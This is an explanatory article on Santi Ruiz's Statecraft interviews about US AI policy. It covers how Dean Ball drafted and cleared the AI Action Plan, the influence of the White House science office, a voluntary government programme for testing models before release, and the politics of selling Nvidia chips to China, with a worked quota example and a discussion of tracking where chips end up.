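# Statecraft: Santi Ruiz's interviews on how AI policy is made

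## What Statecraft is and which interviews concern AI

Statecraft is an American newsletter and podcast in which the journalist Santi Ruiz asks people in and around government how policy gets made. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on science, technology and innovation policy, launched it in 2023. Its guests have included the lead author of the Trump administration's AI strategy, the president's science adviser, and three founders of the office that awarded $39 billion in incentives for chip factories.

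The conversations are mostly about procedure. In the first-anniversary edition of Statecraft, Ruiz said he had hoped to explain to general readers how a rule or a programme gets through an agency, which few outlets do. Political reporters follow elections and party leaders, he said, and trade publications cover single industries, often behind a paywall. Officials can also be unfamiliar with the procedures. Ruiz gave the example of other transaction authority, which legally allows certain agencies to buy things outside the usual procurement rules. He said many staff at these agencies do not know their agency has it.

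The first interview was about PEPFAR, the anti-AIDS programme that the Bush administration started in 2003. Ruiz began with two interviews a month and worked up to one a week. For a time he published only transcripts, and he added the audio later, which makes some dates misleading. For example, Play Podcasts' *Statecraft* directory page dates the interview with Jason Matheny, a former head of research for the intelligence agencies, to June 2025, although the transcript came out in 2023.

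Ruiz has given two accounts of where the idea came from. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he credited Tom Kalil, who was second in command of the White House science office under President Obama. The anniversary edition thanks a friend named Parth for the suggestion. The idea may have reached Ruiz through both of them. IFP also had connections among former staff of Kalil's office, and Ruiz used their contacts to find guests.

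The original plan was to publish exit interviews with civil servants who had just become free to talk. Ruiz later widened it to include political scientists, economists, elected politicians and people still in office. Statecraft had passed 10,000 subscribers by its first anniversary. A January note in Statecraft (2026) put the total a few hundred short of 30,000, with 109 episodes published and a growing readership in Congress and the executive branch.

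Ruiz came from conservative journalism. According to his IFP biography, he covered science and technology for the Washington Free Beacon and ran a community of technologists before he joined the institute as an editor. In September 2026 he told listeners that he was journalist-in-residence at the new School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University. A month later, in *Statecraft*, he introduced a co-host, his successor as IFP's editorial director. The institute's June update, IFP (2026), still listed the series among its publications.

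### The interviews on AI, chips and science

Twelve interviews concern AI, computing power, export controls or how the federal government funds science. Most of the archive is unrelated to AI. Readers' favourite subjects are the CIA and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), and long stretches of the feed cover transit, housing and city government.

| Date | Guest | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
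| 2023 (audio June 2025) | Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, 2015–18 | Forecasting and technology for intelligence |
| Before September 2025 | Tom Kalil | Second in command of the White House science office under Obama | How White House staff gain influence |
| Autumn 2024 | Michael Kratsios | Former US chief technology officer | Protecting and promoting American technology |
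| Undated | Sam Hammond and Jennifer Pahlka | Economist at a Washington think tank; author of *Recoding America* | AI and the capacity of government |
| 10 September 2025 | Dean Ball | Former White House adviser on AI | Writing the AI Action Plan |
| 23 October 2025 | Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office | AI strategy, technology exports, science policy |
| 4 December 2025 | Pierre Azoulay and Dan Gross | Economists at MIT and Duke | Overhead payments on research grants |
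| 12 December 2025 | Mike Schmidt, Todd Fisher and Sara Meyers | Founders of the CHIPS Program Office | Subsidies for chip factories |
| 9 January 2026 | Mike Lauer | Former head of external research funding at the National Institutes of Health | What is wrong with its grants |
| 27 January 2026 | Daleep Singh, Peter Harrell and Arnab Datta | Two former Biden White House officials; an IFP policy director | Tariffs, export controls, industrial policy |
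| 12 March 2026 | Nadia Schadlow | Former deputy national security adviser | Writing the National Security Strategy |
| 30 October 2026 | Caleb Watney | Head of public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving | Spending a philanthropic windfall from AI |

Kalil's interview and the Hammond–Pahlka panel are the hardest to date. Neither is among the episodes that Play Podcasts dates between December 2024 and March 2026, so both probably came out before December 2024.

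The series slowed after March 2026. Play Podcasts counted 74 audio episodes when Schadlow's was the newest, and the feed held 82 when Ruiz released an interview about the Los Angeles transit agency on 12 November. Reletter's *Statecraft* listed 131 newsletter issues in November, a higher total because the newsletter includes the early transcripts and other written pieces. The later episodes cover authoritarian regimes, the Department of Homeland Security, presidential power and the rules for firing federal employees. Only the conversation with Watney starts from AI, and it is about private money.

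A few interviews outside the table are not about AI but are useful background for AI policy. In December 2024, three law professors discussed the courts and environmental review, which matters to anyone building a data centre. In April 2025, Narayan Subramanian, a former legal adviser at the Department of Energy, explained why tools designed to fund research are poorly suited to funding deployment. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, has appeared twice, on performance reviews and on dismissal.

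### The offices behind the policies

Many of the guests worked in the Executive Office of the President, the group of advisory bodies that people usually mean by "the White House". One of these bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), advises the president on science and technology and coordinates the agencies that deal with them. It has no programme budget of its own. Ball thought it had 25 or 30 people when he left in the late summer of 2025; former staff had told him that it had about 150 under Biden.

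The president chairs the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and security policy. The name also covers its staff, which is usually much larger than OSTP's. The two overlap on technology, and Ball said OSTP tends to end up as the NSC's "little brother".

The departments, each led by a cabinet secretary, handle most rules and spending. The Commerce Department is the important one for chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, which forbid the sale of a technology abroad or require a license for it. Commerce also housed the CHIPS Program Office, which chose the chip factories that would receive federal incentives and negotiated the terms with their owners.

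An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. It relies on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, so it needs no vote in Congress. However, it cannot appropriate money, and the next president can revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025 and told his staff to write a replacement strategy, which became the AI Action Plan that July.

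### How far to trust the guests

People tend to describe their own work favorably, and some of Ball's statements in his interview are better evidence than others. He said that Kratsios's OSTP did considerably more than Biden's with a fraction of the staff, but he offered no measure of output and was talking about a team he had just left. His remarks on rank deserve more weight. He had arrived expecting to need a promotion to special assistant to the president, but found that nobody cared about titles below the top grade. This account is first-hand, contradicts what he had assumed, and matches what he had heard from OSTP veterans of every administration since Clinton's second term. His claim that White House staffers heavily influenced the Biden administration's chip controls is weak evidence because, as he acknowledged, he had heard it from others.

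In the anniversary edition, Ruiz told his interviewer that stories about how a law passed are delicate because guests may claim more or less credit than they deserve. Some correct the record by telling him that a feat attributed to them was a team effort.

An hour of talk yields about 12,000 words, and Ruiz aimed to cut that to roughly 6,000. The interviews are on the record, but he has largely let guests see the edited transcript before publication. Some guests insist on full control over the edit, and he said a few of them give a lively interview and then cut the best parts. Readers cannot tell which transcripts were cut this way. The absence of a topic from a transcript therefore proves very little, because the guest may have discussed it at length in the recording.

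Serving officials are the most constrained interviewees. Their press offices can take months to approve an interview and often want the questions beforehand. Kratsios spoke to Ruiz by video link on 18 October 2025, before an audience at a conference in Berkeley. Statecraft (2025) published the interview with a warning that the topics he could discuss were limited, and the White House had not cleared the full video at the time. His answers are good evidence of the administration's official position, but they reveal little about any argument within it.

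Ruiz put the "little brother" remark by Ball, a former official, to Kratsios, a serving one, and asked how an office with so few levers could carry out a strategy. Kratsios answered that there might be "a slight misunderstanding", and that no part of the Executive Office has a budget to do very much. Ruiz added a bracketed note to the transcript saying he was not sure what misunderstanding Kratsios meant. The two men's views are largely compatible, since both accept that OSTP has no money to spend, though only Ball was willing to rank OSTP against the NSC. Kratsios's point is a helpful correction, because it means the NSC's greater weight must come from something other than a budget, such as its staff and the policy processes it leads.

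Exit interviews are useful mainly because people speak more frankly once they have left government. Ball had been out for a couple of weeks when he said that some cabinet secretaries were "total micromanagers" whose habits create a series of bottlenecks beneath them. But he declined to name the former Statecraft guest who had advised him to visit agencies in person, and he would not detail the questions that the personnel office asks appointees. Ruiz has found that mid-career people who hope to return to government make poor guests because they too are protecting their standing.

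Ball is also a friend of Ruiz's, and they have played on the same trivia team. Ruiz disclosed this at the outset and added that he did not agree with Ball on everything. When Ball praised the administration's preference for clear lines of command, Ruiz challenged him with reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was personally approving every contract above $100,000, and that more than 200 contracts at the government's weather and oceans agency were waiting for his approval. Ball conceded that clear lines of command can fail in this way. This concession is more useful than his praise, and Ruiz was able to draw it out because he had read the reports.

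A less visible source of bias is the choice of guests. Ruiz started from IFP's network and asked each person he spoke to for more names. As a result, in seven of the twelve interviews in the table, at least one guest has a tie to him or to IFP. Ball is a friend, and Kalil was a source of the original idea. Watney co-founded IFP and was Ruiz's boss there, and Datta was a colleague. IFP's staff page lists Azoulay as a non-resident senior fellow, and Ruiz helped him and Gross turn their study into a policy brief for IFP. The three CHIPS founders write an IFP series called Factory Settings. Ruiz also joined the board of a $120 million fund for government reform that Pahlka had worked to set up, though he may have joined well after her panel with Hammond.

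The institute has positions on many of these subjects. It campaigns for faster permits and has published proposals for connecting AI data centres to the grid. Its February update, IFP (2026), cited its analysis that unrestricted exports of the H200, an advanced Nvidia AI chip, could shrink America's lead in computing power. These positions affect which questions seem worth an interview and who gets to answer them, but they don't make the guests' accounts false, and Ruiz usually states the connection.

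In the January 2026 episode on economic policy, for example, nobody in the conversation had taken part in the decisions under review. Ruiz said in *Statecraft* that he had set out to find three thoughtful liberals to assess Trump's first year, and he ended up with two Biden officials and an IFP colleague. None of the twelve interviews is with an official who spoke for BIS, the bureau that writes the chip rules, so on export controls the series mostly presents the views of the White House and think tanks.

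## How the White House wrote the AI Action Plan and tried to get it carried out

Dean Ball controlled the text of the AI Action Plan for most of the drafting, and when two agencies' comments conflicted, he decided between them. He described the work to Statecraft a few weeks after leaving OSTP. In June 2026 he discussed it again in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and was more critical of both the plan and the administration. By then he was about to join OpenAI, which has a large stake in federal AI policy.

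### From the order to a draft

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order and commissioned the plan in two separate orders, though Ball and Kratsios both remembered only one. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 executive actions, including Biden's AI order. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which commissioned the plan.

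The second order gave his aides 180 days, until 22 July, to submit the plan to the president. The White House published it on 23 July, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a client briefing by the law firm Skadden. The order set no deadline for publication, so the drafters were not necessarily late.

Trump made three people responsible: his science adviser (Kratsios), his national security adviser, and David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The order required them to coordinate with the budget director, the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, and any department heads whom the science and national security advisers "deem relevant". No department was guaranteed a say in the text, which gave Ball a lot of freedom in designing the clearance process.

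The government asked the public for ideas and received just over 10,000 comments. Ball said a few were extremely useful, such as specific proposals on electricity for data centres, a subject he was still learning. Groups representing dairy farmers raised points he would never have thought of. He wanted a section on agriculture but could not find enough measures he was confident in. Most of the research behind the plan predated his time in government, and he came to think the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas.

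By late April the draft was about 75% the same as the published version. It had three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) with roughly a dozen objectives under each. Every objective had a paragraph of explanation and usually two to six recommended actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and money. Ball spent the next two and a half months negotiating those actions with the agencies.

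### Clearing the plan in pieces

In an ordinary interagency process, every agency with a stake in a document comments on it, and the drafters revise it until the agencies clear it. Ball thought this would go badly for a plan that touched almost everything the government does. He worried that a grumpy career official with 30 years' service might send in many comments on matters far from his job, and that nobody at the White House would know how seriously to take them. More readers also meant a greater chance of a leak.

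Ball sent each agency only the objectives that named it or that he thought affected it. If an agency appeared in one of an objective's five recommended actions, he sent it all five, along with the explanatory paragraph. The Commerce Department, which appears throughout the plan, saw nearly everything. Ball compared the result to 20 or perhaps 40 interagency processes running in parallel. White House offices got the whole plan about a month before the process ended and could comment on any of it. The agencies saw the full text at the last minute, and Ball asked them to clear only their own parts.

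He could do this because the plan only makes recommendations. In his words, it has no "shalls", so an agency could let through a passage it disliked without taking on a legal duty.

Ball credits the design with limiting delay and leaks. It probably helped, but it may not explain the speed. Ball said the three executive orders on AI that Trump signed at the July launch did go through interagency review, and that this was also quick. The deadline and the administration's general impatience may have mattered more than the way Ball divided the text.

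An agency that reads only a few pages of the plan cannot point out that they conflict with another agency's pages, or that the whole plan asks for more than the government has staff to do. In June 2026 Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan reads more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy. He blamed a lack of time and said he would have worked on this with two more months. The clearance process probably didn't help, since only White House offices had a real opportunity to criticize the plan as a whole.

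Ball told Statecraft that the "deep state" is real, and as proof he described memos that gave him two hours to clear a recommendation and left out the context. Officials had much more time in his own process, but they too were asked to approve text without seeing what surrounded it.

Before the agencies replied, Ball used AI to simulate their objections to particular objectives. He wanted to anticipate the first round of complaints, so that when a National Science Foundation veteran told him something was not feasible, he would have an answer or would already have changed the text. He did not say which model he used or how often its predictions were correct.

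### A strategy written around a table

Nadia Schadlow, who led the writing of the 2017 National Security Strategy in the first Trump administration, used a very different process. As she explained in Statecraft's *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made*, she brought the departments together for about a dozen significant meetings. The State Department, the Pentagon, Treasury and Commerce each chose whom to send, generally officials two or three levels below the secretary. She asked people likely to disagree to bring two- or three-page papers on a question such as how to describe sovereignty, and the group argued about them.

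Her reason was that Treasury was less hawkish on China than the Pentagon and the NSC staff, and she thought that if a strategy gave only one faction's view, the others would do nothing to carry it out. Ball tried to win the same cooperation by visiting agencies one at a time.

The difference makes sense given what each document was for. The National Security Strategy sets out a view of the world and leaves most of the specifics to later documents, so the departments have to argue about the view itself. The Action Plan assigns tasks, and an agency can agree to run a testing programme without agreeing with anyone about the future of AI.

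Schadlow also protected her text, sometimes by circulating drafts as PDFs. This made it harder for people to insert words like "robust" and "leverage" but still let them tell her that she had got something wrong. She had learned at the Pentagon that whoever presents the first paper has an advantage, because everyone else must respond to it. Tom Kalil taught his staff in the Obama OSTP much the same lesson as "own the paper". Three officials from different administrations agree on this, which makes it one of the better-supported claims in the series.

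Schadlow's boss, the national security adviser H.R. McMaster, preferred to work at a higher level and, unlike Ball, had directives to issue. According to the summary of *H.R. McMaster on National Security Strategy Making*, a podcast from the British defence institute RUSI, he had top leaders work through a problem and then issued directives to a sometimes reluctant bureaucracy.

### Influence without a budget

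Kratsios told Statecraft that the Energy Department's science laboratories spend almost $10 billion a year and the National Science Foundation about $9 billion. His White House office can bring the heads of the science agencies together in a council and work out what each will contribute, but the agencies do the spending.

Ball describes how a junior member of such an office gets things done. Senior White House staff work on very short timescales (he put the chief of staff's horizon at about ten days) and many knew little about AI, so they wanted someone in the room who could give them a useful answer immediately. He also visited the agencies he worked with most, which he found enormously useful.

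In late May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also national security adviser, reorganized the NSC. Ball said OSTP took over by default many of the technology matters it had shared with the NSC, and he took over anything vaguely related to AI. For example, he might inherit a half-finished executive order and have to circulate it among the agencies that would carry it out. Kratsios partly corroborates this, saying that technology policy had belonged to OSTP in Trump's first term, that Biden's team had moved some of it to the NSC, and that it was now all back at OSTP.

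Kratsios presented the change as purely a gain. Ball thought it raised OSTP's standing inside the White House but perhaps weakened its influence over the departments. A cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist when all the president's senior assistants want the same thing, and much easier when the NSC is no longer taking part. Ball's account is more convincing, partly because it flatters his old office less.

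### Getting an agency to act

Ruiz tested all this on one recommendation, that the intelligence agencies monitor what China's leading AI laboratories can do and report it to policymakers. Ball agreed that it was among the hardest in the plan.

Ball first sought support from agency leaders. During the two and a half months of negotiation he explained the proposals to them, often in person, and he said none of them was surprised by what the plan asked for. It also helped that the president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries took part in the launch. Ball had expected the press to call the plan reckless, but it got a better reception than that, and in his last two or three weeks he noticed many more officials asking for OSTP's view. But he had barely worked with the intelligence agencies, so he had little goodwill with them.

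The next step is to give the agency a reason to act by a set date. Ball said the parts of executive orders that get done are the ones with deadlines, and that an event where the president will speak works even better, because nobody wants to be unready for it. For a new Pentagon site to test drones, he suggested scheduling a visit by the president or the defence secretary. The equivalent for secret intelligence work is less obvious. If an agency still fails to act, OSTP staff should find out what is blocking it and try to settle it directly. If that doesn't work, they need the chief of staff to make a call.

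Ruiz objected that this takes staff. A cabinet secretary cannot personally read a report every two weeks to check that the new monitoring is happening, and OSTP was much smaller than under Biden. Earlier in the interview, Ball had defended the small team by saying that larger ones fight over territory. He imagined ten biosecurity staff and ten biotechnology staff arguing all day about which subject was which. Now he conceded that OSTP would have to grow. Both points can be right, since a few people can write a plan quickly, but following up a hundred recommendations may take more.

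This was also why he left. He said that technical knowledge of AI would not help him get an intelligence agency to act, and that the job needed people who already had relationships there. He also wondered whether, if he stayed, he would become one more official blocking other people's ideas.

### What the agencies had done by late 2026

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations in the plan and checked them against public evidence up to 27 August 2026. It judged that the administration had completed seven and partly implemented 54, and that work was under way on nine. It could not verify the other 33. "Partly implemented" is a generous category, because much of the evidence is guidance, requests for information and announcements.

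Ball estimated in June that someone who could see the classified work would find the plan 30% to 40% done. The classified work may include monitoring Chinese laboratories, which the Wilson Center's review does not mention. The nearest public work comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. It has evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and made a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3, with its British counterpart. But CAISI tests models that Chinese companies have already released. It is not publicly known whether intelligence agencies are looking for what the companies have not released.

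Other recommendations had mixed results:

- **Exporting American AI.** The plan called for packages of American chips, models and applications that foreign governments could buy together. Trump signed an order to set up the programme, and in October 2025 Kratsios said the Commerce Department had a week or two left to launch it. Commerce later reported 78 applications. By late August 2026 it had not publicly named any priority packages, and the Wilson Center found no financing commitment for one.
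- **A market for computing power.** The plan proposed something like a commodity market, where buyers could purchase computing time now or for a future date. The government has not created one. Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements in August to finance computing infrastructure privately.
- **Screening orders for synthetic DNA.** OSTP was supposed to bring DNA suppliers together to share information about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found no sign that it had, though some of the work may be secret.

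Ball's theory of deadlines only partly fits the export programme. A deadline can make a department open an application process, but the deals also depend on companies, lenders and foreign governments. The DNA recommendation is more awkward for OSTP because it called for bringing people together, the one thing the office is designed to do, and needed no other agency's budget. A shortage of staff or attention is a plausible explanation.

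Ball also revised his view of buy-in. In 2025 he had stressed that agency leaders knew what was coming. By June 2026 he thought that career staff and junior and mid-level political appointees were carrying out the plan well, but that cabinet secretaries did not consult it when reacting to a crisis. His main example was that month's export control on Anthropic's most advanced models, which cut off users who were not "US persons" with, he said, about 90 minutes' notice. The plan had aimed to get the world using American AI, and Ball had spent months assuring foreigners that Washington would not switch it off. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, also judged that the White House's response to security weaknesses had departed from the plan.

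### Who can put AI safety on the agenda

In November 2024 Ball suggested that a Trump administration might take AI safety more seriously than a Democratic one, and ten months later he told Statecraft that he felt "great" about this thesis. He argued that the Democratic Party is a coalition of interest groups, so anyone who wants it to act on catastrophic risk must explain why an engineered pandemic is a problem for the teachers' unions in particular. Republicans, he said, respond to large, simple objectives, and keeping humans in control of AI is one they can readily understand.

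A month later, Ruiz interviewed Kratsios at a conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue whose hosts are more worried about AI than Kratsios is, and asked what he would say to them. Kratsios answered that no administration had been more committed to bringing the benefits of technology to Americans. He added that other countries are developing AI with different values, and that the United States cannot control what they do. This is an argument against the United States slowing down on its own, but it doesn't address the hosts' worry that the technology could be dangerous whoever builds it.

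Ball later told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan contained relatively little on how to govern advanced AI, partly because he thought the subject belonged in legislation and partly because the range of acceptable opinion inside the administration was narrow. The second reason weakens his thesis, because it is hard to explain if Republicans were as receptive as he had said.

The administration did take up the issue in June 2026, when an executive order created a voluntary programme for the government to test the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Ball said the details would mostly be classified and that the intelligence agencies, in practice mainly the National Security Agency, would run the programme. According to CNAS's *AI Roundup* (2026), officials met Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 4 August as a step towards settling the framework. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions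 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

This partly supports Ball's thesis, since a Republican White House acted. But Ball himself says senior officials were reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities. They seem to have put safety on their agenda more because of the model than because of anything in Republican philosophy.

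Ball also feared that about 20 people, most with little background in AI, were improvising a system of control that the public could not see. In 2025 he had told Statecraft that officials sometimes classify a policy process to keep other agencies out of the room, and had wondered whether the National Science Foundation even had a secure room to meet in. The testing programme's secrecy risks excluding people in the same way, even if that is not the reason for it.

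Outside the White House, Democrats have done most of the legislating. A California State Senate press release credits the country's first AI safety laws to legislators in California, New York and Illinois, all of them Democrats. Their laws include measures that Ball had favoured, such as published safety plans and independent audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, offered it as a national model while Trump was discouraging states from regulating AI. Ball's picture of the Democrats still has some basis, because a Democratic governor vetoed Wiener's first and stronger bill after the legislature passed it in 2024.

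Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for model testing, and let the government stop dangerous models. Two come from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, and the third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others.

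## Who decides which AI chips China can buy

In his second term, President Trump has personally made the biggest decisions about selling AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department has then written the rules. Dean Ball, however, told Statecraft in September 2025 that Trump's White House generally lets Commerce write its own chip controls. He had heard that White House staff heavily influenced the Biden administration's controls.

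### Who decided under Biden and under Trump

Ball was probably right about Biden. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. BIS published the first broad controls about three weeks later. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times, Ben Buchanan, who worked on technology for the NSC before becoming Biden's special adviser on AI, defended the controls as a way to protect America's lead. None of this shows who chose the technical limits, though it may well have been BIS's own engineers.

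Daleep Singh and Peter Harrell, who both worked on international economics in Biden's White House, gave similar accounts in the January 2026 episode of Statecraft. Singh recalled debates about how far to go, from reducing dependence on China to cutting ties altogether. He and his colleagues called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on the few technologies that matter most for national security.

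Ball's description of the Trump administration fits how it drafted rules better than how it made decisions. After meeting President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. BIS changed its rule the following January. According to a Reuters report, Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), this followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Ball had left by then, so his description may have been fair for the rules he saw.

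Singh thought Trump had given China partial access to the H200 for "not very much in return": some soybean purchases, the resumption of rare earth supplies and a presidential trip to Beijing. Ruiz objected that rare earths mattered a lot. Singh agreed, but thought Beijing believed it could bear more pain than Washington if the two sides kept retaliating. Commerce could not have made the deal alone, because it issues export licences but does not run trade policy, so the decision moves to the president once chips become part of a trade deal.

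Singh said the strategy had changed from containment to "monetization", with a "tolled drawbridge" replacing the high fence. The toll is a 25% tariff that the United States charges when the chips enter the country on their way from Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan to China. The chips probably take this route so that the government can tax them as imports, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Harrell had expected Trump to be a hawk on China, and at first he was, raising tariffs on many Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025. But by the second half of the year Trump wanted a détente, and Harrell saw the H200 rule as part of that.

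Other things continued, including what Harrell described as a bipartisan, though not unanimous, view that China is the main geopolitical challenger and that the United States needs a full set of economic tools to compete with it. Arnab Datta of IFP thought the Trump administration used those tools aggressively but often could not see what a given deal was for. Criticism from three liberals is unsurprising, so their agreement about what has continued is more informative.

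### Whether to sell

Ruiz raised the dispute over a weaker chip, the H20, with Ball. BIS tightened its export limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. Nvidia could sell it freely until April 2025, when the government told the company it needed a licence. The government relented that July. A note in the transcript wrongly says the United States banned H20 exports to China in 2023. Ruiz was also wrong to say that Nvidia's planned B30A, with half the performance of its best chips at half the price, got around the rules. It was far above the 2023 limits, so Nvidia would have needed permission to sell it.

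IFP objected to H20 sales because the limits mainly measured how fast a chip calculates. How fast a chip moves data in and out of memory often determines how quickly a trained model can answer users. The H20 does about 15% as many calculations per second as the H100, an Nvidia chip that BIS had barred, but it moves data about 20% faster. That makes it poor for training large models but good for running them, which matters more as models do more reasoning before they answer.

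Ball set out the case for selling, which he attributed to Huang. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will buy Chinese ones, and the revenue will help Chinese chipmakers improve until they can flood the world market. On this view, the US should keep China dependent on American chips and tighten controls on chipmaking machines, so that Chinese manufacturers fall further behind. Ball called this "a very reasonable strategy" but said the administration had to do more than announce it.

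The case for withholding chips starts with scarcity. Ball said that the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, limits the supply of chips, and that Nvidia would sell every one for at least the next couple of years. A chip sold to China is therefore one that an American company cannot have. In the January episode, the IFP side of the conversation described computing power as America's one advantage in the AI race, and cited colleagues' warnings that chip sales could eliminate it. Another view in the discussion was that the planned H200 sales were too small to do this and were probably a win compared with selling Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation.

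Singh called lock-in "a myth". He said that in 2022 Beijing issued an order, Document 79, requiring state-owned companies to remove American chips by 2027, and that China wanted the H200 only until Huawei could match it. He may have overstated the order. The Wall Street Journal, which revealed it in 2024, described it as a requirement to replace foreign software. Tencent and Alibaba are not state-owned, so an order to state-owned companies would not cover them.

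Beijing's next actions are better evidence for Singh. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

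But the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Beijing restricted imports, and by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them.

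This is a problem for both strategies. Chinese companies clearly want the chips, as Huang's argument requires, but their government will not let them become dependent on them. IFP feared that exports would erode America's lead, but they have eroded it less than the licences suggested. The scarcity argument still holds, because TSMC used capacity to make hundreds of thousands of chips that sat in storage when American companies could have been using them.

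### Ball's quota with numbers in it

Ball wanted a precise rule for allowing "some chips to China." The government would let China buy a quantity Y of a chip X% better than the best Chinese one, so that everyone knew roughly what share of TSMC's output was going to China.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose China's best chip scores 100 on a performance index and X is 20, so American companies may sell China chips that score up to 120. Chips for everyone else score 200. TSMC can make 5 million AI chips a year, and the government sets Y at 5% of that. Chinese factories make 400,000 chips of their own.

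| Computing power added in a year | No sales to China | Sales under the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world | 5,000,000 × 200 = 1,000 million | 4,750,000 × 200 = 950 million |
| China, own chips | 400,000 × 100 = 40 million | 40 million |
| China, imported chips | 0 | 250,000 × 120 = 30 million |
| Lead over China | 25 to 1 | About 14 to 1 |

A quota of 5% nearly halves the lead, because China starts with so little. The limit also rises when China's chips improve. If China's best chip scored 150, American companies could sell it chips that scored 180, and the same 250,000 imports would add 45 million.

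To run this rule, BIS would have to know how good China's best chip is and whether Huawei can make it in volume or has only a few samples. The people best placed to tell BIS have reasons to exaggerate. If Huawei's chips look strong, Nvidia can sell better chips to China, and Chinese companies can buy them. BIS would also need an index that nobody could design around, and the H20 shows how hard that is. It would have to estimate how many chips China makes, smuggles in and rents abroad, or Y would not be the real quantity.

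The rule that BIS published in January 2026 avoids most of these problems. It sets fixed limits on calculation speed and memory, which the H200 meets and the main Blackwell chips do not. China may receive at most half as many of each chip model as American customers buy, and an outside laboratory must test the chips first. Nvidia can count its American sales, so nobody has to estimate Huawei's output. But a cap based on American sales is only loosely tied to how much computing power China ends up with, which Ball's quota was meant to control.

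Ruiz suggested giving American companies the right of first refusal on any chip meant for China. Ball liked the idea ("What could be more America First?") but thought companies could easily find a legal way around it. The January rule includes a mild version of it, in which the exporter certifies that there is enough supply for American customers. Congress considered a stronger version, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025. With the White House's backing, Nvidia lobbied to remove it from the annual defence bill.

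### Finding out where the chips went

A quota only works if chips stay with approved buyers. Ruiz asked Ball about companies in Malaysia that buy chips and pass them to partners in China. Ball replied that the Action Plan takes no position on what the controls should be, but says the government should enforce the ones it has. He first suggested that the intelligence agencies share more of what they know with BIS. He said it "boggles the mind" how much easy progress the government was missing there.

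The resale problem is real. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying NBC. Huang told a Senate hearing in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The House committee said that Nvidia had asked to rely on companies that might be fronts for smuggling. Commerce tried to close gaps in its rules in June and again on 16 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. Huang had just resigned amid allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and was back in his job by the end of the month.

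The plan's more controversial idea was to check where chips are. In the strictest version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This would show that a chip near Kuala Lumpur is not in mainland China, but could not identify the building it is in. Ball did not know whether the checks were feasible or would create a security weakness, and said the plan only called for exploring them.

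The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. But on 30 November it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for government audits, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

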